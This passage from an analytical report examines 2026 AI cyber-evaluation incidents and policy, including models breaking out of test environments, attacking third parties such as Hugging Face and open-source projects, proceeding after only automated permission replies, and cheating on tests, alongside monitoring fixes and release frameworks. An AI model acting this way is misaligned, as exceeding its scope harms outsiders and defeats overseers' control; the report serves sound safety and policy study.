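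| Way out of scope | Security infrastructure around the test | Open-source projects on a simulated internet |
| Astra, no rule about the internet | – | 60 of 499 runs (12%) |
| Astra, internet use forbidden | – | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) |
| Astra, overall | No attempts | – |

The results are compatible because the tests gave models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI's test checks whether a model will attack the system that is testing it, while AISI's checks whether it will attack uninvolved third parties that might be useful to it, as Mythos 5 had done in July. A model could easily avoid one kind of attack and not the other, especially if its developer had trained it to avoid a recently publicized failure. OpenAI says that after the breach it increased training on staying within scope and built some of that work into its next models. In September it added a note to Astra's system card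 that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

AISI's comparison of the two prompts supports Schneier's view that instructions matter, since one explicit rule cut attacks by a factor of 30. But it doesn't support relying on instructions alone, because at an attack rate of 0.4% per run, there would still be about a 39% chance of at least one attack in 122 independent runs, the number in AISI's July test.

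Astra didn't reliably stop after asking for permission either. In a subset of cases that AISI had picked as likely to cause trouble, Astra tried to ask in 81%, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

Astra often suspected that the environment was fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in it. If it attacked only because it believed nobody could get hurt, the 12% figure overstates what it would do on the real internet. But when Mythos 5 published its malicious package during Anthropic's tests, it had wrongly convinced itself that it was in a simulation, so a model's confidence that it is in a simulation does little to protect outsiders.

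### What the testers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on contractors. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that Anthropic also temporarily halted some training. By September, Anthropic was publishing new cyber results for Mythos 5.1, which suggests that at least some testing had resumed.

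OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and shut down the research model. It also paused some training, including part of Astra's. Its new test environments are meant to keep one compromised component from giving access to the internet or to other internal networks. Monitors must now read the reasoning of any model at Sol's level or above whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

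AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access, which had been the default on its ranges. It is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test, and it checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Its later tests on Zero Energy ran without internet access. The router error there stayed inside the simulation, but it shows why containment can't depend on every setting being correct.

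### Fidelity against containment

Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but less like a real attack. Models can no longer look up a published exploit or fetch a tool, so a low score may only mean that they lacked something any attacker could download. Testers can supply the tools through an internal service, but when OpenAI did this, the service became the route out of the test environment. Testers can also simulate the internet, as AISI did with Astra, but the model may notice the simulation.

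Several other precautions reduce realism much less. A monitor that only watches doesn't lower the score of a model that stays in scope. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, which wasn't running on the ExploitGym tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Removing impossible tasks would make the tests safer and their scores more accurate.

Clear instructions also take little effort to add. OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Before using that setup for capability tests, a tester would need to know whether it also makes the model worse at the assigned exploits.

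Much of the apparent conflict between realism and containment therefore arises from live internet access. The case for allowing it is weak for most exploit tests, because the model already has the target and the flaw. The case is stronger for ranges meant to show what a well-equipped intruder could do. A list of permitted sites would preserve much of the realism in those ranges, though those sites would need protection from the model. Giving up such tests would have its own drawbacks. Schneier called refusing to test "the stupidest thing to do", since attackers will find out what the models can do anyway.

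The industry had not agreed on a standard for containing these tests by the end of August. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that its security experts still saw open questions about which controls and governance the industry should adopt. Irregular is writing a white paper on running cyber tests securely. OpenAI said it would bring together national institutes, independent testers and other developers. It also said it would review how it decides on internet access, lowered safeguards, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test.

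According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. The Hugging Face inquiry was an early trial of this. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full records of agent activity. They considered this a strong precedent, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information from their report. The agreed scope also did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate, which another company running such tests would need to know.

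## How developers turned test results into release decisions

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted a model because it did well in cyber tests, some of which had protections switched off. They had to decide even though nobody had measured how much the models would help a real attacker. Results from a test with protections switched off can justify restricting a model without proving that it is dangerous.

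### What a pass or a fail is worth

A model that can't exploit an unprotected target is unlikely to exploit a protected one, so failing a test with reduced defences is good evidence that the model poses little risk. Passing is weak evidence of high risk, because normal defences would stop many of the models that pass.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, in the sense that releasing it widely would lead to serious attacks. A dangerous model would pass the weakened test 95% of the time, and a harmless one 40% of the time. On a second test, with the target's protections on, a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time and a harmless one 5%. The developer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate the chance that the model is dangerous given the result of either test alone.

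| Test (illustrative) | If the model fails | If the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Protections off | 0.9% | 21% |
| Protections on | 2.3% | 64% |

The weakened test is the better one for clearing a model, and the realistic test is the better one for convicting it.

A model's failure on the test is reassuring only if the testers got its best performance. If they used poor tools or stopped too early, even a dangerous model might pass the reduced-security test only half the time. In that case, a failure would lower the chance that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 8.5%.

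### When a restriction is worth its cost

Call the chance that the model is dangerous p, the harm that a restriction would then prevent H, and the cost of the restriction C. The developer should restrict the model if

p × H > C

which means whenever p is greater than C/H. Suppose H is 100 and C is 15, in whatever units the developer uses for harm. The developer should then restrict any model with more than a 15% chance of being dangerous. A pass on the weakened test puts the chance at 21%, so the developer restricts the model. After a fail it releases the model.

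Given this pass, there is a 79% chance that the model is harmless. The developer can still be right to restrict it, because releasing a dangerous model is much worse than holding back a harmless one.

C includes lost sales, but much of it falls on defenders, who go on missing flaws that the model would have found. Mozilla had Mythos Preview's help with Firefox, but some software makers had no access to it. These losses add up over time. At 5 units a month, they reach 15 after three months and 25 after five, which is more than the 21 units of expected harm in the example. A longer restriction also prevents more harm, but only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

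Developers can change this calculation in two ways. Giving the model to vetted defenders first reduces C. If C falls from 15 to 5, a 5% chance of danger is enough to justify withholding the model from everyone else. Safeguards that stop most misuse reduce p, so a developer with good safeguards can release a very capable model. Developers have used both approaches in their 2026 release decisions.

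### OpenAI's first High rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a High level for cyber capability and a Critical level above it. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, applying the level to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution. A month later, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it extended the safeguards for that level to a general-purpose model.

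OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges and a benchmark called CVE-Bench to assess High capability, but had retired both by September because they had become too easy for its models. A good capture-the-flag score was weak evidence of real danger, but the High rating also placed a fairly light burden on OpenAI. It still released the model, with more safeguards, and introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme for vetted users in the same month. When the burden of acting (C) is that low, the rule favours acting on weak evidence.

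### Project Glasswing

Anthropic imposed a much stricter restriction in April. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public and launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to "a limited group of critical industry partners and open source developers" so they could secure the most important software before similar models became widely available.

Carlini and colleagues set out the evidence, which came from tests under very different conditions:

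- The Firefox exploits ran without the browser's process sandbox.
- In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, the model took complete control of ten fully patched targets. It had one try at each of roughly 7,000 entry points.
- In open-ended work on real software, it found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and browser. One browser exploit combined four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.
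- Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

The Firefox result would have been a weak reason to withhold a model. The browser exploit that escaped both sandboxes is much stronger evidence, because the missing sandbox was the main objection to the Firefox test. The engineers' experience comes closest to showing uplift for novices, but it is an anecdote from employees of the company that built the model.

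Outsiders could check little of this in April, since maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. Anthropic published hashes of some of its reports, which are short fingerprints that let readers confirm later that the reports existed at the time and haven't changed. It promised to release each report within 135 days of telling the maintainer, which meant by 20 August for flaws it had reported before the launch. It also paid security professionals to review 198 of the model's bug reports, and they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Their agreement supports the claim that the flaws were serious but is little evidence of how many the model could exploit.

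Carlini and colleagues defend the restriction by comparing the model to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Security researchers once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, but fuzzers became an important tool for defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same path, after a risky period in which attackers could gain more if developers release models carelessly.

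This argument supports delaying release rather than restricting it permanently. The comparison with fuzzers is also imperfect, because a fuzzer finds crashes and leaves a person to write the exploit, while Mythos Preview can write the exploit too. That makes the risky period more dangerous than it was with fuzzers, which strengthens the case for a delay but makes a good eventual outcome less certain.

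### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI kept its next major model, GPT-5.6, at High, reasoning that the two stronger versions, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI used the models' failure as evidence of lower risk, but failing a test this hard is less reassuring than failing an easier one would be.

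The breach of Hugging Face in July showed the limits of that reasoning. A model's failure in one setup can't rule out success with more agents and more time. Sol played only a small part in the breach, though, so it doesn't show that the rating was wrong.

OpenAI reversed the burden of proof for its next model, Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests run over the previous few days and on expert assessments. It paused some internal work on Astra and began further testing.

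The expected-cost rule supports this kind of early action, since the pause was easy to reverse and a mistaken decision not to pause might not have been. But readers could easily mistake the announcement for a finding. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities", which OpenAI had not yet concluded. The article was about GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with fewer restrictions. OpenAI was offering it to vetted defenders, which reduced what defenders lost by waiting for Astra.

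On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack and carry it out from start to finish against "hardened targets".

Both conditions depend on the word "hardened". GPT-5.6 stayed at High because of that word, and without it, a test with the sandbox off could count towards a Critical rating.

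OpenAI's benchmark results can't show whether Astra meets that part of the definition. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but that benchmark leaves out the full browser and may have included flaws Astra already had information about. On Sandbox Bench, an internal test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those OpenAI uses to contain its own models, while Sol broke into one. The test left out the further layers of protection that surround such software in real use.

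#### The expert-led tests

The finding therefore rests mostly on two tests against a real browser and a real operating system, neither of which OpenAI names. OpenAI's experts supervised the tests for safety and checked the results, but they could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents.

After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

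The browser test is a rare case in which testers restored missing defences and gave the model time to adapt. Astra needed 12 more hours to get its exploit working against the restored protections. When Wang and colleagues restored the defences in ExploitGym, most of the exploits stopped working. The browser result covers only one exploit, and the experts don't say how much protection was missing, but it suggests that a strong model with enough time can reuse much of its work from a weakened target.

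In the 12-hour operating system test, Astra raised an ordinary user's rights to full control of the machine. An attacker would first need access to that machine. OpenAI's September announcement says that Astra combined several flaws, but the system card says that it found several and used one. Combining flaws is usually harder, so the announcement makes the result sound more impressive.

### The dispute over "hardened"

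Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. This seems at first to contradict OpenAI. AISI later also used the word "hardened" in describing its simulated company network.

| Tester | What the tester called hardened | Astra's result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A browser's official stable release | Full compromise after 41 hours in total | One product |
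| OpenAI | An operating system in a "hardened configuration" | Full control in 12 hours | Attacker already has an account |
| Irregular | "Fully hardened" targets | No success | Term not defined |
| AISI | A company network with strong controls | Success in every completed run | Attacker starts inside, no response team |

The statements by OpenAI and Irregular are compatible if they describe different targets. The standard public version of a browser has strong protections, but an organisation can add more, and Irregular may have used "fully hardened" only for systems with such additions. This explanation fits the operating system less well, because OpenAI describes it as specially hardened.

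The testers may also have put in different amounts of effort. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, whereas OpenAI gave Astra web access and let one browser attack run for more than a day. Astra might have broken some of Irregular's targets under OpenAI's conditions. OpenAI reasonably withholds the names and settings of the products it tested to protect users who haven't patched. As a result, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

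Irregular's result still matters for the definition because the first condition requires success against *many* hardened systems, and OpenAI describes two in detail. Astra's other zero-days add some breadth, but several were in targets that had a protection removed or were less protected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) restates the threshold more plainly as exploiting flaws across many "well-protected systems", but omits the requirements that the systems be critical and that the exploits cover every severity. Astra meets this looser version more clearly than the formal definition.

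OpenAI was nonetheless right to apply the Critical level. Two successes against real, protected products make it much more likely that Astra could succeed against others, and the rating led to stronger safeguards rather than a ban. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a "meaningful risk to real-world systems". But the rating is a less certain measure of Astra's abilities than it sounds, and it doesn't show that Astra can break any well-defended system.

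### Who could use Astra, and for what

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the Critical finding. A limited set of organisations received it first, and the company promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. The restrictions on what each group could do with the model outlasted this delay.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that the public version of Astra helps with defensive work such as secure code review but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. Approved defenders can get more help through Daybreak, which OpenAI divides into two tiers.

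| Access | Who gets it | Cyber work allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, flagged account | Users OpenAI considers higher risk | Refuses most work that could serve attack or defence |
| Standard | Paying users and API customers | Secure code review and similar defensive work |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations and verified individuals | General models for finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches |
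| Daybreak Red | Approved security researchers and testers | Specialised cyber models for authorised attacks and exploit checks |

Even within Daybreak, OpenAI gave Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers before opening them to Daybreak Blue. In November it added *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised model. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, OpenAI rates it Critical, offers the model only to selected partners and trusted defenders, and limits its riskiest tools to approved network addresses.

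Defenders who get access to the model benefit greatly. Business Today reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 new high-severity flaws in Firefox and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The report doesn't say which of the kernel's protections were on, so it is unclear how many of the exploits would work on a normal computer. Either way, learning about the previously unknown flaws helps maintainers.

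Safeguards make work harder for defenders outside the programme. Axios reported in August that the leading models were often refusing requests from many of them. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to disrupt users more at launch than it wanted in the long run, and warned that they might block legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

OpenAI staged the release partly for safety, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that starting with a limited group would also let the company expand its computing capacity, because Astra is "a very large model". The few days' wait is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous OpenAI thought the model was. The restrictions on exploit work are better evidence, since they continued after the wider release.

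### GPT-6.2 Astra went to everyone at once

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November without giving defenders a head start. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that the model became available in ChatGPT Work, the Codex coding tool and the API at the same time. Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users could use it in ChatGPT Work and Codex that day.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out with the model and includes a section on the tests that informed the company's assessment of Critical cyber capability. AISI had finished its own tests four days before the model came out but did not publish *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) until 1 December, two weeks after the release. The public learned only then that the model had taken over AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs.

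AISI tested OpenAI's model with the cyber safeguards switched off, and in a passage quoted by Mathur it notes that a real attacker would also have to get in and evade any defenders. The result therefore does not show that any customer could use the released model to take over a company.

The role of capability tests had changed since April, when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its abilities. By September, OpenAI was releasing a model it rated Critical, arguing that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. It treated the weaker GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High and gave them the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6. OpenAI now used capability tests to determine how strong the safeguards had to be, and its decision to release depended on whether those safeguards worked.

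Once a developer accepts that a model is highly capable, another exploit score adds little to a release decision of this kind. The developer needs to know how often determined users get past the safeguards. OpenAI had some evidence on this for the first Astra, but the company produced that evidence itself and its release depended on it. The evidence included jailbreak tests and a retrospective test, which suggested that OpenAI's production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

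### What Anthropic's and Google's frameworks commit them to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the published safety policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic and Google, and found most of the commitments too vague to predict what a company would do. They scored each policy on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

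The policies generally name cyberattacks as a risk but are much weaker at defining how much risk is too much. All twelve developers scored below 25% on this, and their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. This suggests that an outsider could not have used either Anthropic's or Google's policy to predict how the company would treat an exploit that works only with the sandbox off.

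Anthropic's and Google's policies differed in one respect that matters when evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic was the only developer to describe in detail a role similar to a chief risk officer, whose job is to question release decisions. Google was among the developers that scored zero or close to zero on this criterion. But these scores measure what the policies promised in 2025, and a company may do more or less than it promised.

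Stelling and colleagues also found that several developers judge risk relative to their competitors. Under the expected-cost rule, a competitor's release of a similar model lowers H, because restricting your own model then prevents less harm. This weakens the case for restriction. The reasoning may be sound for each company, but if every company follows it, the least cautious one sets the standard for all.

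OpenAI also made its final decision on Astra internally. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough. Both relied on a longer report that OpenAI keeps private because parts of it could help attackers.

### Marketing and unequal access

Bruce Schneier described the Mythos Preview launch as a publicity exercise, since calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how good it is. This was a reasonable criticism at the time because Anthropic's strongest claims were about flaws that nobody else could yet examine. Mozilla's severity ratings have since removed much of the basis for it. A restriction can be good publicity and still be justified, so whether outsiders can check the evidence matters more than the developer's motive.

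*OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) criticises OpenAI in its headline for releasing the model "anyway", a month after pausing work on it. This is unfair, because OpenAI had added safeguards during that month. The better question is whether those safeguards were strong enough.

The more serious objection to restricted access is that it favours organisations that are already well protected. A developer that chooses its partners decides whose software gets fixed first. Large companies have the contacts and staff to join such a programme, while a small hospital or a volunteer maintainer may not know that it exists. The partners may also gain a commercial advantage over competitors who have to wait.

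Anthropic replies that Glasswing includes open-source developers and concentrates on software that everyone depends on. When a partner fixes a flaw in a browser, all of the browser's users benefit, including those without access to the model. This argument is convincing for shared software, but these fixes don't protect the private code and badly configured networks of organisations outside the programme.

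OpenAI has tried to widen access instead. Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security* reports that in April the company wanted to give defenders the broadest possible access without opening powerful cyber capabilities to everyone. Individuals can now apply to Daybreak if they verify their identity and turn on extra account security. But a larger programme has more accounts for attackers to steal or obtain by deception, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted users among the threats it plans for. It is also restricting access in countries it considers high-risk. Defenders in those countries may be limited to the standard version or to the open-weight models that local attackers can already use.

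## What governments ask of test conditions and how they read the results

OpenAI and Anthropic ran or commissioned most of the tests behind their 2026 release decisions, and judged the results themselves. A government that wants more say in these decisions can set rules for developers' tests, as the European Union has done, or test the models itself, as Britain does with the developers' consent.

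### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that come with the most advanced capabilities. Developers can comply by following the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, whose *Safety & Security Chapter* explains how to test. The independent experts who drafted the chapter assumed that the duties would fall on only about 5 to 15 companies.

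Every developer that signs the Code must assess four risks. One is "cyber offence", and its description mentions automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation. The developer must test for this risk but can choose the method, such as a benchmark, a simulation or a study of human uplift. The Code does not require an exploit test or a cyber range.

The Code requires that testers have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, so testing only the filtered public version would not be enough. Testers also need enough engineering support to find refusals and software bugs that could lower the score, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve.

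The Code is much vaguer about the target. It doesn't specify whether to leave a program's mitigations on or whether a simulated network needs defenders. It does require external validity, meaning that the results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Developers can show this by, for example, documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. A developer may therefore test exploits without the browser's sandbox, provided it doesn't conclude more from the results than they support.

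The duty to match attackers' elicitation is hard to apply because each developer writes its own scenarios of who might misuse the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

The Code does describe one outside attacker precisely, but to help developers decide how well to protect their own models from theft. This attacker is roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure, but no access to the target at the start. If developers used the same description for capability tests, most published tests would look badly under-resourced. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times on Zero Energy, its hardened company network, at a median cost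 of $168 per run, and €1 million would pay for more than 5,000 runs at that price. But AISI's agents started with a connection to the network, which the Code's attacker would first have to obtain.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about elicitation in their tests with the Code's requirements. It notes, for example, flexible token limits in cyber tests. Such a comparison shows which techniques a developer says it used, but not whether a determined attacker could have got more out of the model.

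### Who sees the European results

Developers must give the EU's AI Office a full report on the model by the time they put it on the market. A developer that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can submit an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The Office might therefore see the detailed test results three weeks after customers get the model, and the public receives a summary at most.

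No official has to approve the release. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using measurable capability levels it set in advance, and must withhold or restrict the model if the risk is too high. It must also leave a safety margin that reflects, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. AISI's mistaken forecast for Zero Energy suggests that this margin should be wide. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the institute had been raising its forecasts all year and that progress still outpaced them.

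The European Commission can act after a model is released. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and allow it to request information, get access to models and recall them. A recall could work for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it would do little about an open-weight model that attackers had already downloaded.

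The reports must explain how the developer ran and scored each test, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five is too few to detect cheating reliably. In AISI's study, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, so five random runs would include an attempt only 49% of the time. The AI Office would need 23 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one, and 37 for Mythos Preview, which cheated less often. The Office can ask for more samples, and should routinely do so for cyber tests.

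The Code also requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. This duty covers the model's whole lifecycle, including development, so it could apply if a model breaks into a real company's systems during a pre-release test.

### Britain's voluntary tests

In *Government response on cyber security for AI*, UK ministers promised binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems" and a stronger role for the institute that is now AISI. As of September 2026, the government had not turned this promise into law. AISI still depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and in a 2025 post it called its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary.

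The European and British arrangements differ on almost every point.

| Question | EU, for developers that sign the Code | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers test for cyber risk? | Yes | No |
| Who sets the conditions? | The Code for the model, mostly the developer for the target | AISI, for its own tests |
| Who sees the results? | The AI Office in full, the public in summary | AISI, and the public when AISI publishes |
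| Can the government delay a release? | No prior approval, but it can order a recall | No |

AISI runs demanding tests despite having no legal power. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, a higher bar than the European minimum of matching the relevant attackers. Testing at the upper limit is the better guide if a model's weights may be stolen or if attackers will have months to improve their methods, while matching a particular attacker is better for estimating what that attacker could do soon.

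Under a voluntary arrangement, AISI has little control over how much time it gets for testing. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November 2026, and OpenAI released the model four days later. The four days of testing aren't directly comparable to the European guideline of 20 business days, which includes designing and debugging the tests, because AISI already had its range. But they left little time to fix a problem such as a misconfigured router and rerun the tests.

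AISI has also published a template for "inability" arguments, in which a developer tries to show that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. A model's failure on a reduced-security test could support such an argument, provided the developer has strong evidence that it elicited the model's capabilities well.

### Joint British and American tests

The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability.

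A government can test an open-weight model without asking the developer, but the results can't delay a release that has already happened. They are most useful when the government uses them to tell defenders how much time they have before open-weight models catch up with a restricted model.

Joint tests also give institutes a reason to agree on methods. An international network of government institutes met in Seoul in July to continue outlining best practice for evaluations. AISI's post about the meeting also covers open questions. In October, AISI set out the technical practices it thinks AI developers most urgently need, which it plans to develop with the industry.

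### How the National Cyber Security Centre read Zero Energy

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, wrote that the Zero Energy results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine. But Help Net Security reports that he also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

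The two conclusions are consistent because they concern different organisations. The first is about the best-protected ones, which would have some protections that Zero Energy lacked. The second is about the networks that the NCSC commonly sees, many of which are weaker than Zero Energy. The test network had no response team, which makes the test unrealistic for a large bank, but a small company with nobody watching its network at night is in much the same position during those hours.

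The second conclusion is still a judgement that goes beyond what AISI measured. AISI acknowledges that most organisations use cloud-based security tools, which its tests didn't include. "Some share" could mean 2% or 40%, and testing on one simulated network isn't enough to tell which.

Haigh's advice to act now is easier to defend, because the barriers that keep most attackers from using Astra's full abilities are temporary. He cites a lag of four to six months before open-weight models match the best closed ones, and expects models comparable to Astra to become openly available during 2027. A lag that long after Astra's release in September 2026 would put them between January and March 2027. AISI's July estimate of the lag was slightly longer and too rough to give a date, so Haigh was right to name only a year. An organisation that needs a year to replace its old systems can't wait for a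 more realistic test.

Haigh recommended cutting unnecessary internet exposure, patching flaws within hours, and taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. He also wants organisations to be able to isolate and recover compromised systems while keeping critical services running. He admitted that none of this is new. Because these measures also protect against human attackers, they would be worth taking even if Zero Energy overstated the danger. Patching within hours is the riskiest of them, since a rushed patch can break a working system.

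#### A government check on a developer's rating

AISI's results also gave some outside support to OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. CursDeGuvernare reports that the models' research-like behaviour supports the rating.

Zero Energy matches part of OpenAI's definition of Critical well, because AISI gave the agents a goal without telling them how to reach it. It is a weaker match for the requirement of an end-to-end attack, because the router error let the agents skip breaking in from outside. The result therefore makes OpenAI's rating more credible but doesn't confirm every part of it.

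### Warning early or waiting for stronger evidence

Several authorities issued warnings on weaker evidence than the NCSC had in December. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Making clear that it was relaying other people's claims, the agency warned that the newest models could "reportedly" cut the time needed to find flaws and build exploits from months to hours.

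*A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, was less consistent. It attributes to Anthropic the claim that Mythos Preview can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits, but states as fact that the model has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Few outsiders could check that second claim when Anthropic launched the model. Mozilla's later figures make it more believable, but readers should still be able to tell whether an authority has tested a model or is repeating the developer's claims.

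British ministers relied partly on the trend in AI capabilities. Computer Weekly quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, telling businesses to plan for AI capabilities to "rapidly increase over the next year". She pointed to OpenAI's expansion of its trusted access programme as a sign that the change wasn't confined to one company.

#### The financial regulators

Britain's financial authorities made the strongest claim. In a 2026 joint statement, the Financial Conduct Authority (which regulates financial firms), the Bank of England and the Treasury wrote that frontier models' cyber capabilities are "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and scale and lower cost. The statement names no model and cites no test.

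Public tests support the claims about speed and cost better than the comparison with skilled people. The evidence for that comparison is little more than one anecdote from ExploitBench and AISI's rough estimates of how long experts would need to complete its cyber ranges.

The authorities asked firms to ensure their boards understand the risk, to fix flaws faster and more often, and to manage risks from suppliers and open-source software. They also asked firms to consider automated defences and whether they have suitable insurance. These requests are moderate, and the authorities stressed that they were reinforcing existing messages, not introducing new expectations. They also recognised that faster fixes carry operational risks, which are a serious concern for a bank that processes payments all day.

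Pinsent Masons reports further warnings shortly before OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, including from the FCA and from Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board. AISI published its results on Zero Energy three months later. If the regulators had waited for those results, banks would have had three months less to prepare.

Early warnings are usually sensible because preparation costs little compared with a serious breach. A regulator needs stronger evidence to recall a model, because a recall takes it away from defenders as well as attackers. But boards may stop paying attention to warnings if every new model prompts the same alarm with no indication of what anyone tested.

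### Whose tests to rely on

The EU relies mainly on developers' own tests, but the Code also requires outside evaluators. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. Outside evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in their management. A security company that earns most of its income from one AI developer might not qualify, even if its work is good.

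Once a model is on the market, developers must also give some independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similar, safer models. Developers can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. If this works as written, outsiders could repeat a developer's exploit test with the safeguards on and off, which would be much better than having to trust a system card.

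A regulator also needs people who can understand the results. In 2025, the EU was about to gain legal power over releases but lacked skilled testers. In their statement on the Code that year, the experts who led the drafting urged the European Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They also praised Britain's AISI for hiring leading specialists even though it has no regulation to enforce.

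The Government Cyber Coordination Centre cautioned that evaluating models in synthetic environments gives only a limited understanding of the real world, and it tested them on the British government's own code. These tests provide realistic evidence of how models help defenders, but much less evidence of what an attacker could do.

The best arrangement would combine these approaches. Developers are best placed to test early versions, and a government institute can use targets the developer hasn't seen to check the results that matter most for release. The institute would need a legal right to access and a guaranteed minimum time for testing.

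### Whether rules should fix the conditions

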